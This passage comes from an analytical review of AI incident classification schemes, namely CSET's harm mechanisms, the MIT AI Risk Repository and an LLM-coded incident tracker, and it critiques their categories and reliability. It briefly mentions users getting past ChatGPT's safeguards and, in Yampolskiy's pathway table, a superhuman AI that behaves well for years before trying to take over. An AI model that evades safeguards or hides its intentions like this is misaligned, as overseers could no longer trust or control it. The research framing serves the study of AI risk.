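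The type of harm can still narrow the search for a cause. If a car injured somebody, a physical system was involved, and there may have been a police or safety investigation. The autonomy field is more useful because it records whether a person was in a position to intervene. In the first taxonomy, a human oversaw the system's actions in 36 of the 100 incidents and made the final decision in another 14, so at least half of the incidents involved someone who might have caught the problem. The coders did not record whether that person had the time, information or authority to catch it, so the data cannot show whether a workable check existed.

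### Six mechanisms of harm

Mia Hoffmann derived the six mechanisms from patterns that recurred in the incidents CSET had already coded. Three are intentional and three are not:

| Mechanism | Definition | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Harm by design (intentional) | The developer built the system for a harmful purpose | "Nudify" apps that create sexual images of people without their consent |
| AI misuse (intentional) | Someone uses a system to do harm, against the developer's intentions | In 2023, users of the forum 4chan made hateful imitations of celebrities' voices with ElevenLabs' software |
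| Attacks on AI systems (intentional) | A cyberattack causes the system's harmful behaviour or inaction | Users wrote prompts that got past ChatGPT's safeguards and made it produce violent and discriminatory text |
| AI failure (unintentional) | The system makes an error, malfunctions, gets worse over time or gives biased output | An algorithm in Arkansas miscalculated home-care hours for more than 19% of the people in a programme for the disabled |
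| Failure of human oversight (unintentional) | People working with the system do not notice or overrule its bad output | Reviewers declared more than half of a set of English tests invalid after software had flagged 97% as suspected cheating |
| Integration harm (unintentional) | A working system does harm as a side effect of its use in a particular setting | Starbucks' scheduling software cut costs but gave staff unpredictable shifts and incomes |

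More than one mechanism can contribute to the same incident, so a coder can record both a false facial recognition match and an officer's trust in it. Unlike the failure causes in GMF, the mechanisms cover people and settings as well as software.

Hoffmann's examples show that a "failure of human oversight" can reflect a gap in what anyone knows about designing human checks. People tend to accept a machine's output too readily, and researchers do not yet know how to prevent this reliably. Explaining the output sometimes makes the bias worse, and people who know more about AI may distrust good recommendations. It would therefore be a mistake to treat "AI failure" as the capability gap and "failure of human oversight" as the process failure.

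The English-test case probably does not. The testing organisation ETS used voice recognition to look for people sitting the exam for others, and two members of staff had to agree before it declared a result invalid. The British government then used these decisions to cancel visas. The bias might have been hard to see in a single decision, but anybody who looked at the totals would have noticed that the software was flagging nearly everyone. Hoffmann concludes that no one looked. If ETS had the totals, it had a workable check, and this was a process failure.

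Incidents coded as attacks can also include both those where the company had a workable technical fix and those where it didn't. Some known vulnerabilities in AI models have no effective patch, or have one that costs too much or causes other security problems. A company that left such a vulnerability open may have had no workable technical fix, although it could perhaps have limited what the system was able to do. Another company might have neglected a patch that worked.

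Negligence has no separate label. Hoffmann acknowledges that intent is a spectrum, with negligence and reckless disregard of foreseeable harm falling between intentional and unintentional harm. To judge such cases with certainty, a coder would need to know how developers and deployers made their decisions, and that information is generally unavailable. Hoffmann therefore treats harm in borderline cases as unintentional unless there is evidence to the contrary. The rule is fair to the companies, but it groups some of the worst process failures with harms that nobody could have foreseen.

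### The sample of 200

Hoffmann derived the mechanisms from incidents that were not randomly selected, and the AIID had grown by more than half since that work began in 2023. To check that the mechanisms still applied, Hoffmann categorised 200 incidents drawn at random from the database. AI failure contributed to 89 of them, more than any other mechanism.

The figure of 89 out of 200 (44.5%) has a margin of error of about seven percentage points as an estimate for the whole database. Because the AIID depends on press coverage, the figure is not an estimate for AI harm in the world as a whole, and Hoffmann suspects that integration harm is underrepresented relative to misuse.

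In 48 incidents, just under a quarter of the sample, Hoffmann could not tell harm by design from misuse. For example, someone had made a fake sexual image or a piece of malware, but the reports did not identify the model used. The image might have come from a general-purpose generator that a user had misused, or from an app built to make such images.

In these 48 cases, the coder cannot get far in looking for a cause, because without knowing whether a user misused a general-purpose generator or the developer built the app to do harm, the coder cannot say whose precautions to examine. If a user misused a general-purpose generator, the coder can ask whether its developer knew of a safeguard that would have blocked the request and left it out. If the developer built the app to do harm, any missing safeguard was deliberate, and it is more useful to ask about the app store, the payment company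 or the law.

The exercise supports the claim that the six mechanisms fit a broad range of incidents, but it provides less evidence that another person would apply them in the same way. Hoffmann describes the results as the author's own analysis and gives no agreement statistic, and whoever devises a set of categories is likely to find them easier to use than others would. The boundary between AI failure and integration harm looks especially hard to apply. Hoffmann codes Amazon's promotion of vaccine misinformation as integration harm because the search and recommendation algorithms were promoting popular products, as they normally do. Another coder could reasonably call the same ranking "biased output", which is part of the definition of an AI failure.

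### Two explanations for every AI failure

Hoffmann acknowledges that the largest category, AI failure, explains little. If people used the system as its developer instructed, a failure means that existing practices for evaluating systems and managing their risks are not yet effective enough to make deployment safe, that developers and deployers have not implemented those practices sufficiently, or both.

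This is close to the distinction between a capability gap and a process failure, with two differences. A standard safety test may be ineffective while another workable measure exists, such as having a person review each decision. If the deployer knew of that measure and did not use it, the failure would still be a process failure. The other difference is that even good practices let some errors through, so the first explanation is available for any system that fails. Hoffmann accepts that some AI failures are probably inevitable even with strong regulation and rigorous standards. The either-or statement is therefore true of almost any failure, and can't by itself be used to decide whether research or enforcement is needed.

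From the label alone, anywhere from none to all of the 89 incidents could be process failures, because a coder assigns the label based on what the system did. If the output was wrong or biased, the coder labels the incident an AI failure. The coder does not record what tests existed at the time, whether the company ran them, or what it did with the results.

The Arkansas case shows how evidence of what organizations failed to do can help a coder. When the state introduced the algorithm, many people lost care hours although their health had not changed. They complained, but neither the agency nor the software supplier found the mistake. A lawsuit then forced them to inspect the software, and they found that it mishandled conditions including diabetes and cerebral palsy. An earlier inspection probably would have found the error too, so at least the harm that continued after the complaints began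 looks like a process failure. A coder can say so only because the court case exposed what the agency and the supplier had failed to do.

Most of the other AI failures that Hoffmann mentions lack such a history. For example, LinkedIn's search algorithm apparently favoured men's profiles over women's at one point. Reports of the bias would be enough to apply the label, but they would not show whether LinkedIn had tested for differences between men and women, or whether a correction would have made the search useless. Without that information, the correct choice is to give no verdict.

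Hoffmann takes the 89 cases to suggest that people keep deploying AI for purposes it cannot yet reliably serve. This interpretation mixes the two explanations, because the unreliability may be a limit of the technology, but somebody decided to deploy the AI. Whether that decision was a process failure depends on what the deployer knew about the weakness, and the sample contains no information on that.

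### Does capability matter less than governance?

Hoffmann concludes from the incidents that the risk of harm has so far correlated only weakly with the capabilities of models, and has depended more on the context and governance of a system's design, testing and deployment. On this basis, Hoffmann criticizes policies that use computing power as a proxy for danger and concentrate on the most advanced models.

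"Capability" here means how powerful a model is in general, often measured by the amount of computation used to train it. This is different from a capability gap, because a very powerful model can fail through carelessness and a simple one can fail in a way that nobody yet knows how to prevent.

Part of the argument is sound. A rule that applied only to the largest models would have missed the Arkansas algorithm and Starbucks' scheduling tool, two specialised systems that seriously harmed people who depended on them. A few well-documented cases are enough to show that such a rule would miss serious harms, and the AIID contains many.

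The claim about correlation needs more evidence than the fact that many of the examples involve single-purpose systems. Hoffmann did not code the incidents by computing power or any other measure of capability, and reports no correlation coefficient. Specialised AI has also been in use for longer and in more places, so it would produce many incidents even if each system were fairly safe. If 1,000 specialised systems caused 100 incidents and 10 general-purpose systems caused 10, the specialised systems would account for 91% of the incidents, but the general-purpose systems would have caused ten times as many per system.

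A further problem with the comparison is that the sample includes no measure of governance either. Hoffmann says that developers' and deployers' governance processes are generally hidden from outsiders. It is difficult to see how governance, which nobody could observe in most cases, can be ranked above a factor that nobody measured. The natural comparison would be with well-governed systems of similar power that did less damage, but these are mostly absent from the AIID.

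The 89 AI failures don't clearly support governance over capability as an explanation. A system that makes errors may be too weak for its task, and a more capable one would then have done less harm. But the same improvement could make a model more useful to fraudsters. Greater capability might therefore reduce harm through one mechanism and increase it through another, and an overall correlation near zero would hide both effects.

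The mix of incidents is also changing. MIT's *Incident timeline*, which uses a language model to classify AIID entries, attributes around half of reported incidents to systems that generate video, voices or images. It also shows the share attributed to a lack of capability or robustness falling between 2021 and 2025. Hoffmann's sample came from the whole database, so it combined these newer cases with incidents from years when there were few general-purpose models. CSET's *Key Takeaways From "The Mechanisms of AI Harm"* acknowledges that the pattern may change as such models spread through the economy and government.

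A proper test would need data on how many systems were in use at each level of capability, how much people used them, and what precautions their operators took. Hoffmann asks governments to require incident reports with more detail about the systems involved. Such reports could supply some of the missing facts about harmful cases, but the test would also need data on similar systems that caused no harm.

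## The MIT AI Risk Repository: coding risks by entity, intent and timing

The MIT AI Risk Repository applies causal coding to risk entries that researchers copied from published documents, whereas the taxonomies described so far label events that reportedly happened. Some entries describe harms that have never occurred, such as an AI system improving itself until nobody can control it. The repository therefore records how authors explain AI risks, and the number of entries doesn't show how often harms occur. The MIT AI Risk Initiative, which runs the repository, instructs AI assistants that use its data to distinguish predicted risks from reported incidents.

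### What the repository contains

To compile the repository, Slattery, Saeri and colleagues (2026) gathered 17,288 records through searches and suggestions from experts, as they report in *The AI risk repository*. They screened 7,945 of these, using software that learned from their choices which records were likely to be relevant, and read 91 in full, of which 43 qualified. A document had to propose its own classification of AI risks in general, so the team left out work on a single sector, country or type of risk. They copied out each category and subcategory of risk in its authors' words, and some entries are as short as "privacy risks".

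The repository's first version, released in August 2024, had 777 entries from 43 documents, according to MIT Sloan's *New database details AI risks*. By April 2025 the repository had 1,612 entries from 65 documents. The current version, from December 2025, has 1,725 entries from 74 documents, all but five of them published after 2020.

The 1,725 entries describe fewer than 1,725 distinct risks because the documents overlap heavily, and a document that divides its subject finely adds more entries than one that doesn't. The first 43 documents supplied about 18 entries each. The MIT AI Risk Repository's *Repository Update* (2025) reports that the nine documents added in April 2025 supplied roughly 600, or about 67 each. Those nine documents supplied more than a third of the entries in the database at that point, so the way they described risks had a large effect on any overall percentage.

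Each entry can get two kinds of label. The causal taxonomy covers how a risk comes about, and the domain taxonomy covers the type of hazard or harm. Slattery and colleagues developed the domain taxonomy from an earlier list of risks from language models. It has 24 subdomains in seven domains:

- discrimination and toxicity
- privacy and security
- misinformation
- malicious actors and misuse
- human-computer interaction
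- socioeconomic and environmental harm
- AI system safety, failures and limitations

Most of these subdomains describe harms, much as CSET's categories do. One, "Lack of capability or robustness", sounds more like a cause, but it doesn't isolate capability gaps. In their April 2025 preprint, Slattery and colleagues include four situations in it: the system lacks a skill, it meets conditions that its training did not cover, unusual inputs disrupt it, or its designers overlooked something or left a bug in it. A missing skill may be a capability gap and a design oversight may well be a process failure, but the subdomain records only that the system performed badly.

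### Yampolskiy's eight pathways

The causal taxonomy began as a classification of ways in which an AI system could become dangerous. Yampolskiy (2015), in *Taxonomy of Pathways to Dangerous AI*, sorted these by when the danger arose and what produced it. Two stages and four kinds of cause give eight pathways, some of them much more speculative than others:

| Cause | Before deployment | After deployment |
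|---|---|---|
| On purpose | Someone deliberately trains the system on unsafe data | A hacker reverses the system's goal, so that it tries to increase cancer cases |
| By mistake | A programmer leaves a bug in the code | The system mishears a spoken command |
| Environment | People obtain a complete AI system from an alien signal | A cosmic ray flips the one bit that keeps the system friendly |
| Independently | A self-improving system develops its own goals | A superhuman system behaves well for years, then tries to take over |

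Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, was most concerned about the top row, and argued that AI made malevolent on purpose would be the most dangerous and hardest to defend against. Yampolskiy acknowledged that the grid was an untidy way of organising such scenarios, because dangerous properties can enter at both stages and most of the problems would fit several categories.

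Design mistakes are hard to code by timing. Yampolskiy lists them both before deployment, when somebody makes them, and after deployment, because the finished system may still contain them. A coder has to know whether "when" refers to the error or to its effects, a problem that carried over into the repository.

### How the pathways became three factors

Slattery and colleagues adapted the grid through "best-fit framework synthesis", a method for building a classification quickly by starting from one that already exists. It works like this:

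1. Collect the published frameworks on the subject.
2. Choose the one that best suits the purpose.
3. Use it to code a sample of the material, in this case the risk entries.
4. Look for common themes among the entries that do not fit.
5. Add, remove or redefine categories to accommodate them.
6. Code more entries and repeat until the categories stop changing.

The main advantage of starting from an existing framework is speed, since nobody has to derive categories from hundreds of entries. The drawback, which Slattery and colleagues acknowledge, is that the framework influences how all later material is interpreted. They chose Yampolskiy's because it was simple, comprehensive, adequately defined and often cited.

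The AI Risk Repository first split Yampolskiy's "cause" into two questions to make his taxonomy usable. Coders had to decide whether the cause lay inside or outside the AI system and, separately, whether anyone intended the result. Timing was a third question. The preprint's appendix describes three later rounds of changes.

In the first round, three authors coded some entries and found it hard to decide what the "cause" of a risk included, because it seemed to cover intent and timing as well. They replaced "cause" with "actor", meaning mainly an AI system or a human. In the second round, two authors concluded that most of the clearly described risks fitted one of two labels on each question, so they reduced every question to two labels and an "other". Four experts and potential users then reviewed the result. One objected that "actor" confused AI agents with AI tools, since a gun is not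 an actor even when a person kills with it. The authors changed the word to "entity" and wrote fuller definitions of intent.

The most important change here came in the first round, when the coders dropped "cause" from the causal taxonomy because they could not apply it. They kept who acted, whether the outcome was expected and when the risk occurs. These facts are useful, but they do not explain why the responsible people or systems acted as they did.

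### Definitions and shares

Every coded entry gets exactly one label for each factor. The table gives the current definitions, slightly shortened, with the share of coded entries in three versions of the repository. Where the sources give no figure for "other", the table shows the remainder.

| Factor | Label | Definition | 2024 | April 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entity | Human | A decision or action by humans causes the risk | 34% | 39% | 38% |
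| | AI | A decision or action by an AI system causes it | 51% | 41% | 42% |
| | Other | It arises from human-AI interaction, or the entity is ambiguous or unspecified | 15% | 20% | 21% |
| Intent | Intentional | It is an expected outcome of pursuing a goal | 35% | 34% | 35% |
| | Unintentional | It is an unexpected outcome of pursuing a goal | 37% | 35% | 35% |
| | Other | The description does not make the intent clear | 28% | 31% | 30% |
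| Timing | Pre-deployment | It occurs before deployment | 10% | 13% | 13% |
| | Post-deployment | It occurs after training and deployment | 65% | 62% | 62% |
| | Other | It occurs at both stages, or at no clearly stated time | 25% | 25% | 25% |

The 2026 figures cover 1,480 of the 1,725 entries. Most of the others were too vague to code or did not describe a risk. Yampolskiy had not defined deployment, so the team took it to mean use by end users, not just developers.

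The share of risks attributed to AI fell by ten percentage points between the first version and April 2025. The drop need not reflect any change in AI, because the figures depend on which documents the repository includes, and the team added 22 in that period, including the nine with some 600 entries.

The definition of "Other" under entity also differs between sources. In the preprint it meant some other reason or an ambiguous one, and the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *What are the risks of Artificial Intelligence?* still had that wording in June 2026. The 2026 paper adds risks that arise from people and AI interacting. Slattery and colleagues note that the source documents rarely discussed such interactions explicitly, so the 21% gives little information about them.

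The definition of intent depends on what somebody expected, which can differ from what they wanted. Suppose a company foresees that its rushed product will make harmful errors and releases it anyway to beat a rival. One coder could call the errors intentional because the company expected them as a result of pursuing its goal, while another might call them unintentional because the company would have preferred to avoid them. In the April 2025 version, 42% of entries in the small subdomain on competition between AI developers were coded intentional and 42% unintentional. This split may partly reflect differences between the documents, but it doesn't help anyone looking for process failures, because cutting corners under competitive pressure is a typical cause of them.

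There is no evidence on whether independent coders would agree. Three authors shared the coding, but only one coded each entry, discussing it with the team where necessary. The paper's two agreement figures concern which documents to include in the review. Two authors agreed on 21 of 23 records (91%) in a calibration exercise, and on all of a 10% sample of full texts. Slattery and colleagues say they have not tested whether outsiders can apply the taxonomies reliably, and recommend that somebody do so.

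### One hiring model, three sets of codes

The coders followed a strict rule: they coded each risk as its authors had presented it, without guessing what the authors meant. This keeps the coders' own theories out of the data, but it gives the grammar of a sentence a great deal of influence. Consider a company whose hiring model favours men because its developers trained it on the CVs of past employees, most of whom were men. Authors could describe the risk in several ways:

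| Description | Entity | Intent | Timing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developers unknowingly choose unrepresentative CVs to train a hiring model | Human | Unintentional | Pre-deployment |
| A hiring model inadvertently ranks qualified women below men | AI | Unintentional | Post-deployment |
| Bias is a concern in automated hiring | Other | Other | Other |

All three descriptions could refer to the same model. The first starts with the choice of data and the second with the model's output, and this difference alone changes two of the three codes.

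This probably happened often. In the April 2025 version, coders attributed 70% of the entries on unfair discrimination to AI and only 15% to humans. Yet Slattery and colleagues emphasise in their own description of that subdomain that humans program the systems, provide the training data and decide how to process it. They also acknowledge that some authors meant to hold developers responsible for bias but wrote phrases like "the model generates", which led coders to choose "AI".

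This problem affects advice based on the figures. Slattery and colleagues suggest that regulators could address risks attributed to humans through training requirements and those attributed to AI through technical standards. For the hiring model, the remedy would then depend on how an author happened to word the risk. They give better advice elsewhere in the paper, where they note that many "AI risks" require people to act differently during design, development or governance.

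### Identical codes for a capability gap and a process failure

The codes would be insufficient even if they were better worded. Suppose two hospitals use software to recommend doses of a drug, and doctors approve every dose. In both, the software recommends higher doses than the doctors would otherwise have given. The higher doses help most patients but damage the hearts of those with a rare genetic variant. The developers had left the variant out of the training data, and none of them expected the harm.

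At one hospital, the harm results from a capability gap, because it happens before anybody in medicine knows that the variant affects the drug. The developer has tested the software thoroughly, but no test available at the time would have revealed the danger, and monitoring detects nothing until the harm has occurred. The other hospital's case is a process failure. Researchers described the effect ten years earlier, and suitable data and a cheap genetic test are available, but the developer never checked the literature.

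The repository codes both cases as "AI, unintentional, post-deployment" if an author writes that the software recommends harmful doses, and as "human, unintentional, pre-deployment" if the author writes that developers omitted important genetic data. The domain taxonomy does not distinguish them either, since "Lack of capability or robustness" fits both. The cases differ in the state of medical knowledge on the date of the harm and in what the developer did about it, but the repository has no field for either.

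Nobody could fill in such a field for most risk entries anyway, because an entry about a harm that might happen one day has no date, developer or skipped check. Coders could still ask whether a workable measure exists today. The MIT AI Risk Initiative has a separate database of proposed mitigations that might help with this, but it warns users to distinguish the measures from evidence that they are effective, so finding a measure there would show only that somebody had proposed it.

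### Why the categories are so broad

Slattery and colleagues kept the categories coarse because they wanted one set of labels for documents on everything from hiring algorithms to superintelligence, and because many entries were too brief to support finer distinctions. Two labels and an "other" covered most entries. The researchers accept that this may sacrifice accuracy for clarity, simplicity and complete coverage. They acknowledge that the repository omits, among other things, the likelihood and severity of each risk, and whether an entry describes an intermediate problem, such as a poorly trained model, or the eventual harm. They also found broad causal categories too unspecific to be useful on their own, so they added the domain taxonomy.

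Li et al. and Hadan et al., who both coded real incidents by hand, consider such categories too broad to guide prevention. The criticism is fair, because an engineer who learns that a risk is "AI, unintentional, post-deployment" still doesn't know what to change. The repository is a good index to the literature, and the problem would matter less if that were its only use, but its creators also recommend that developers use the causal codes to find opportunities for mitigation. *The Eticas AI Risk Taxonomy* (2026), which focuses on auditing, makes a similar but milder criticism, calling the repository "a map of the territory, not a tool for traversing it" and treating this limitation as a trade-off for comprehensiveness.

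Later adaptations have changed the labels without solving the problem. *Astra* (2026) divides timing into development, deployment and usage, which at least separates training faults from deployment mistakes. But it codes a failure intrinsic to the design as caused by the AI system, whereas the MIT coders would choose "human" if an author blamed the designers. Figures from the two schemes are therefore not comparable, even where the labels look alike.

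*RiskNet* (2026) applies the three factors to incidents in the news and removes "other" from all of them, leaving eight possible combinations. This produces tidier data, but a coder with a vague article must choose between human and AI, and between intentional and unintentional, even if the journalist didn't know which applied.

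## Applying the MIT categories to incidents with a language model

The AI Incident Tracker applies the MIT repository's categories to incidents in the AIID. Simon Mylius, an engineer, developed it around the time of a fellowship at the Centre for the Governance of AI in early 2025, and the MIT AI Risk Repository now hosts it (MIT FutureTech, *Simon Mylius*). A language model codes the incidents, so the tracker covers far more of them than the GMF or CSET annotators did.

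Chen, Do and colleagues (2025) had tried this on a small scale in *Advancing AI Incidents Classification*. They had OpenAI's GPT-4 classify 17 AIID incidents by type of harm, location and other details, and compared the results with their own manual coding. They planned to continue with all 628 incidents in their dataset, which they considered too many to code by hand. GPT-4 sometimes made up categories outside the taxonomy when the instructions did not set out explicit steps. Its labels came closer to the manual ones when the researchers included worked examples.

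### Two model calls per incident

Mylius (2025), in *Scalable AI Incident Classification*, described a tool that sent each incident to Anthropic's Claude Sonnet model twice:

1. In the first call, the model read the raw reports, summarised the incident and listed the reported harms. It then assigned the MIT domain, subdomain and causal labels.
2. In the second call, the model rated the severity of each harm on a scale adapted from CSET's harm categories.

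The second call received only structured information about the harms, because Mylius had found that commentary in the news reports contributed to wrong ratings. But this meant the second call probably could not recover a harm that the first had missed.

The tool also stored a short justification for every label and a confidence rating for each incident. The rating depended partly on whether the reports contained enough information. The justifications show why the model chose each label, much as the comments in GMF do. The AIID's page for these labels has no confidence field, so its users cannot filter out the doubtful incidents.

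The company Arcola AI built and runs the current pipeline, which used Claude Sonnet 4 as its production model by mid-2026. The severity scale has grown from 10 to 13 categories of harm, each with five levels, according to the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Harm Taxonomy*. According to the Initiative, the tracker also assigns each incident a risk level under the European Union's AI Act, and each incident's page now lists possible causes that the model identified.

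### Counts for 988 incidents

In July 2026, the AI Incident Database had the tracker's labels for 988 incidents, about two-thirds of its total. The last column below gives the repository's own figures for the share of risk entries in each category.

| Factor | Label | Incidents | Share of incidents | Share of risk entries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entity | AI | 699 | 71% | 42% |
| | Human | 281 | 28% | 38% |
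| | Other | 8 | 1% | 21% |
| Intent | Unintentional | 560 | 57% | 35% |
| | Intentional | 416 | 42% | 35% |
| | Other | 12 | 1% | 30% |
| Timing | Post-deployment | 958 | 97% | 62% |
| | Pre-deployment | 22 | 2% | 13% |
| | Other | 8 | 1% | 25% |

The tracker now covers 1,600 incidents, according to the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *How is AI harming us?* The share of intentional incidents has risen to about half, while the pre-deployment share is still 2%. The rise probably comes from newer entries about scams and deepfakes. In an earlier run, MIT attributed 35% of all incidents to malicious actors, but 57% of incidents from 2025.

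"Other" has almost disappeared. This is partly because a news story about a particular crash is more specific than a phrase like "privacy risks". But news stories often leave intent unclear. The students who filled in CSET's first taxonomy marked intent as unclear in 24 of 100 incidents, while the model chose "other" for intent in 12 of 988. The comparison is rough because the two codebooks define intent differently, but the gap is large enough to suggest that the model often picked a definite label where a person would not have.

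The model coded 416 incidents as intentional but attributed only 281 to humans and eight to "other", so at least 127 incidents must be labelled both "AI" and "intentional". Many of these are probably cases such as deepfake scams, in which a person intended the harm and the software produced the harmful content. The label is defensible, because the definition of "AI" as an entity includes "generating harmful content". But it confuses a tool with its user, the problem that had led the MIT team to rename "actor" as "entity". The figure of 699 is therefore not a count of incidents in which an AI system was at fault.

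### Why the timing label says so little

A label is informative if it varies from one incident to the next. Information theory measures this in bits, using the share *p* of incidents with each label:

H = −Σ *p* log₂ *p*

Learning an incident's label provides log₂ 3, or about 1.58, bits of information if three labels are equally common, and none if every incident has the same label. In the AIID data, intent provides about 1.07 bits and entity 0.93. Timing provides 0.22 because 97% of incidents are labeled "post-deployment".

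This also makes agreement on timing nearly worthless as evidence of careful coding. Two coders who assigned the three timing labels at random in these proportions would agree 94% of the time, compared with 58% for entity and 50% for intent.

The label varies so little because the incidents the AIID collects nearly always become visible after deployment, even if somebody made the decisive mistake long before. An unreleased system can seldom harm the public, and journalists seldom hear about it when it does. The error in Arkansas's home-care algorithm, for example, was apparently in the software from the start, but people lost care hours only once the state was using it. The definition gives coding errors as an example of a pre-deployment risk, but the model evidently dated nearly every incident by when the harm occurred.

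Sidhu and colleagues list as an open problem whether taxonomies of possible risks can be adapted to past incidents. The timing category clearly suits risks better than incidents. For risks, it at least separates authors who worry about training from those who worry about use. For incidents, it would be more useful to record when someone could first have prevented the harm, because a skipped test before release and an ignored complaint afterwards call for different remedies.

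### The 253 incidents of "lack of capability or robustness"

The most common subdomain, with 253 incidents, covers AI systems that "fail to perform reliably or effectively under varying conditions". As with risk entries, the label records only that a system performed badly, so the 253 incidents are not a count of capability gaps.

Some capability gaps may also be missing from the 253, because the tracker assigns only one subdomain to each incident and some gaps belong under a different one. If a chatbot invents a damaging accusation against a real person, "False or misleading information" fits well, even if no developer at the time knew how to prevent this. An attack through a weakness that nobody could patch would fit the subdomain for security vulnerabilities. The number of capability gaps among the 988 incidents could therefore be higher or lower than 253, and it can't be estimated from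 the labels.

The trend is just as easy to misread. The share of incidents in this subdomain fell between 2021 and 2025. AI systems may have become more reliable, but the share would also fall if other kinds of incident grew faster. MIT reports that the proportion involving fraud, scams and targeted manipulation rose every year over the same period. TIME, which has used the tracker's data, wrote that reports of malicious actors using AI had risen eightfold since 2022. If there were 100 performance failures every year while malicious incidents rose from 50 to 400, the share of performance failures would fall from 67% to 20% with no improvement in any system.

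### How closely the model matches human coders

The first evidence on reliability came from informal spot checks. Mylius estimated in April 2025 that the model's severity rating might differ from a human's by one or two points for about 20% of incidents, and by much more for a few. Differences were more common for qualitative harms than for quantities such as money lost. Mylius advised readers to treat the trends as illustrative until a proper study had tested the labels. The checks covered only severity, so there is no error rate from them for entity, intent or timing.

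The tracker's pages now describe the pipeline as agreeing with expert consensus about as closely as two independent experts agree with each other. They still list an article on the subject as forthcoming, and according to the tracker's home page, nobody has completed a systematic validation study. The fullest published evidence is a pilot, the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026).

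In the pilot, two reviewers with backgrounds in AI research each coded ten incidents, using only the raw AIID reports and the same instructions as the model. They then discussed their differences and settled on a consensus label for each rating. The researchers compared eight language models, including Sonnet 4, with this consensus. The baseline was how often the two reviewers had agreed before the discussion.

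All eight models scored well above the baseline on the causal taxonomy. The EU risk levels were much harder, and four of the models did worse than chance. The researchers then had Claude Opus 4.6 read the models' reasoning and propose clearer instructions. With these, Opus 4.6 matched or exceeded the baseline on all five taxonomies in the pilot. It also gave the same answer an average of 94% of the time across repeated runs on the same incident, compared with 69% for the least consistent model.

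The comparison is easier to pass than it sounds, for three reasons. First, consensus labels should contain fewer mistakes than either reviewer's original labels. Suppose each reviewer independently picks the right one of two labels 80% of the time. They will agree on 68% of incidents (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2). If they then settle on the right answers after discussion, a model that is right 70% of the time will beat the 68% baseline despite being less accurate than either reviewer.

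The causal result also has no correction for chance agreement. The researchers counted exact matches over 30 ratings (three factors for each of ten incidents), and a third of those ratings were for timing. If the sample had the same mix of labels as the 988 incidents, two coders choosing at random in those proportions would match on about 67% of the ratings. The researchers found the causal taxonomy the easiest for the models, and part of the reason is probably that most incidents have the same timing label.

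The baseline for severity was low, with the two reviewers' agreement at 0.31 on a version of kappa that gives partial credit for near misses. The researchers describe this as only "fair". A model can match that level of agreement and still be a poor guide to how serious an incident was.

Ten incidents is also a very small sample, and the researchers refined the EU instructions on the same ten they used for the final comparison. They acknowledge both limitations and plan a larger study with some incidents held back for testing. They also plan to recode the whole database with the new model and instructions. Until they do, the pilot's best results do not apply to the labels already published.

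### Agreement and truth

Even a large study of this kind would measure only whether the model codes reports as an expert does. The pilot's reviewers could not use outside information, which makes the comparison fair but means that a gap in a report affects the reviewers and the model equally. Suppose a newspaper reporter blames "the algorithm" for cutting off a family's benefits, unaware that a manager had switched off the manual review that would have caught the error. The reviewers and the model would probably all code the incident as "AI, unintentional, post-deployment", and so agree perfectly while missing the manager's decision.

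Using several models has the same limitation. *Incident-Data Robustness Analysis of the OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications (2026)* (2026) had three language models independently classify 6,639 incidents and treated their agreement as a sign of confidence. The study could check precision by hand only for the security records, which engineers had written, and not for the 342 incidents from the AIAAIC repository. Those incidents read like journalism, so they are the closest to what the AIID contains.

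To test whether a model's labels are true, researchers could take incidents that a court or safety agency later investigated, give the model only the early press coverage, and compare its labels with the official findings. The incidents would need to be from after the model's training, or it might already have learned the answer. Such a test would be especially useful for the tracker's list of possible causes, which comes closest to explaining why an incident happened but was not among the five taxonomies in the pilot. A language model can easily suggest causes that are typical of a kind of system, as the GMF annotators did for Facebook's translation error, whether or not they apply to the case.

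### Asking a model what would have prevented the incident

In 2024, De Miguel Velázquez and colleagues used language models to classify 639 incidents. *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI* (2025) found that malicious use was common and contrasts this with the earlier work. The difference may come mostly from the samples, since the 2024 study covered AI in general and the later one covered only generative AI, which is particularly useful to fraudsters.

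The same group's next study, *The Quiet Path from Seemingly Minor Design Errors to Workplace AI Incidents* (De Miguel Velázquez, Šćepanović and colleagues, 2026), examined causes further. It used GPT-5 to find the workplace incidents among 1,256 in the AIID. In a larger validation than the tracker's, two researchers independently coded 100 incidents as workplace or not, with a kappa of 0.79. GPT-5's agreement with their consensus was 0.66 at first and rose to 0.85 after the researchers revised the instructions to exclude the main errors. They measured the improvement on the same 100 incidents, so the model might do less well on new ones.

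GPT-5 identified 286 workplace incidents, and the researchers could match 214 of them to particular work tasks. They had surveyed workers about which traits an AI system should have for each task, such as being practical or imaginative. They then used two questions to decide whether the wrong trait had caused an incident. For a lawyer who wanted a practical system, the questions would be:

1. Was the AI too imaginative?
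2. Would the incident still have occurred if the AI had been practical instead?

If the answers were yes and no, the researchers counted the mismatch as a cause. By this test, mismatched traits caused about 83% of the workplace incidents.

The second question is valuable because it addresses what would have prevented the harm, which the MIT labels do not record. It is also much harder to answer than whether something happened at work, and the kappa of 0.85 does not measure agreement on it. News reports rarely contain evidence about how a different system would have behaved. Answering yes to the first question and no to the second would also not show that a more practical system was available. If a legal research tool invents cases, a tool that never did so would have prevented the harm, whether or not anybody knew how to build one.

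De Miguel Velázquez and colleagues also estimate that 74% of the mismatches could be attributed to developers. They asked 197 developers which traits they would prefer for each task. If these developers preferred the trait that had caused an incident, the researchers counted developers as possibly responsible for it. But the developers surveyed were not the people who had built the systems. Their answers are good evidence of a general difference between developers and workers, but they can't show what a particular company knew or whether it ignored a workable alternative. The 74% is therefore not the share of mismatches that were process failures.

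### Scale and recoding

Mylius gives two reasons for automating the work. The first is scale. The tracker has labelled more than three times as many incidents as the GMF and CSET annotators combined. The second is that a model can recode old incidents under a new scheme. When MIT added psychological harm, epistemic harm and child sexual exploitation to the severity scale, the pipeline could apply them to the whole database. Human annotators would have had to reread every report, which gives them a strong reason to keep an outdated codebook.

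Recoding also makes it easier to ask better questions. Researchers could have a model search all 1,600 incidents for any preventive measure that was available beforehand, and for evidence that somebody had skipped it. The model might supply a plausible measure from general knowledge, but *Whose Risks Count?* (2026) has coding rules that guard against this. The coder must support each label with an exact quotation from the incident's records or articles, and answer "unknown" if there is none. Under such rules, most answers about skipped measures would probably be "unknown". People could then investigate by hand the much shorter list of incidents in which an article or court document mentions an earlier warning or an unused check.

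## Two hand-coded studies: generative AI incidents, and privacy and ethics incidents

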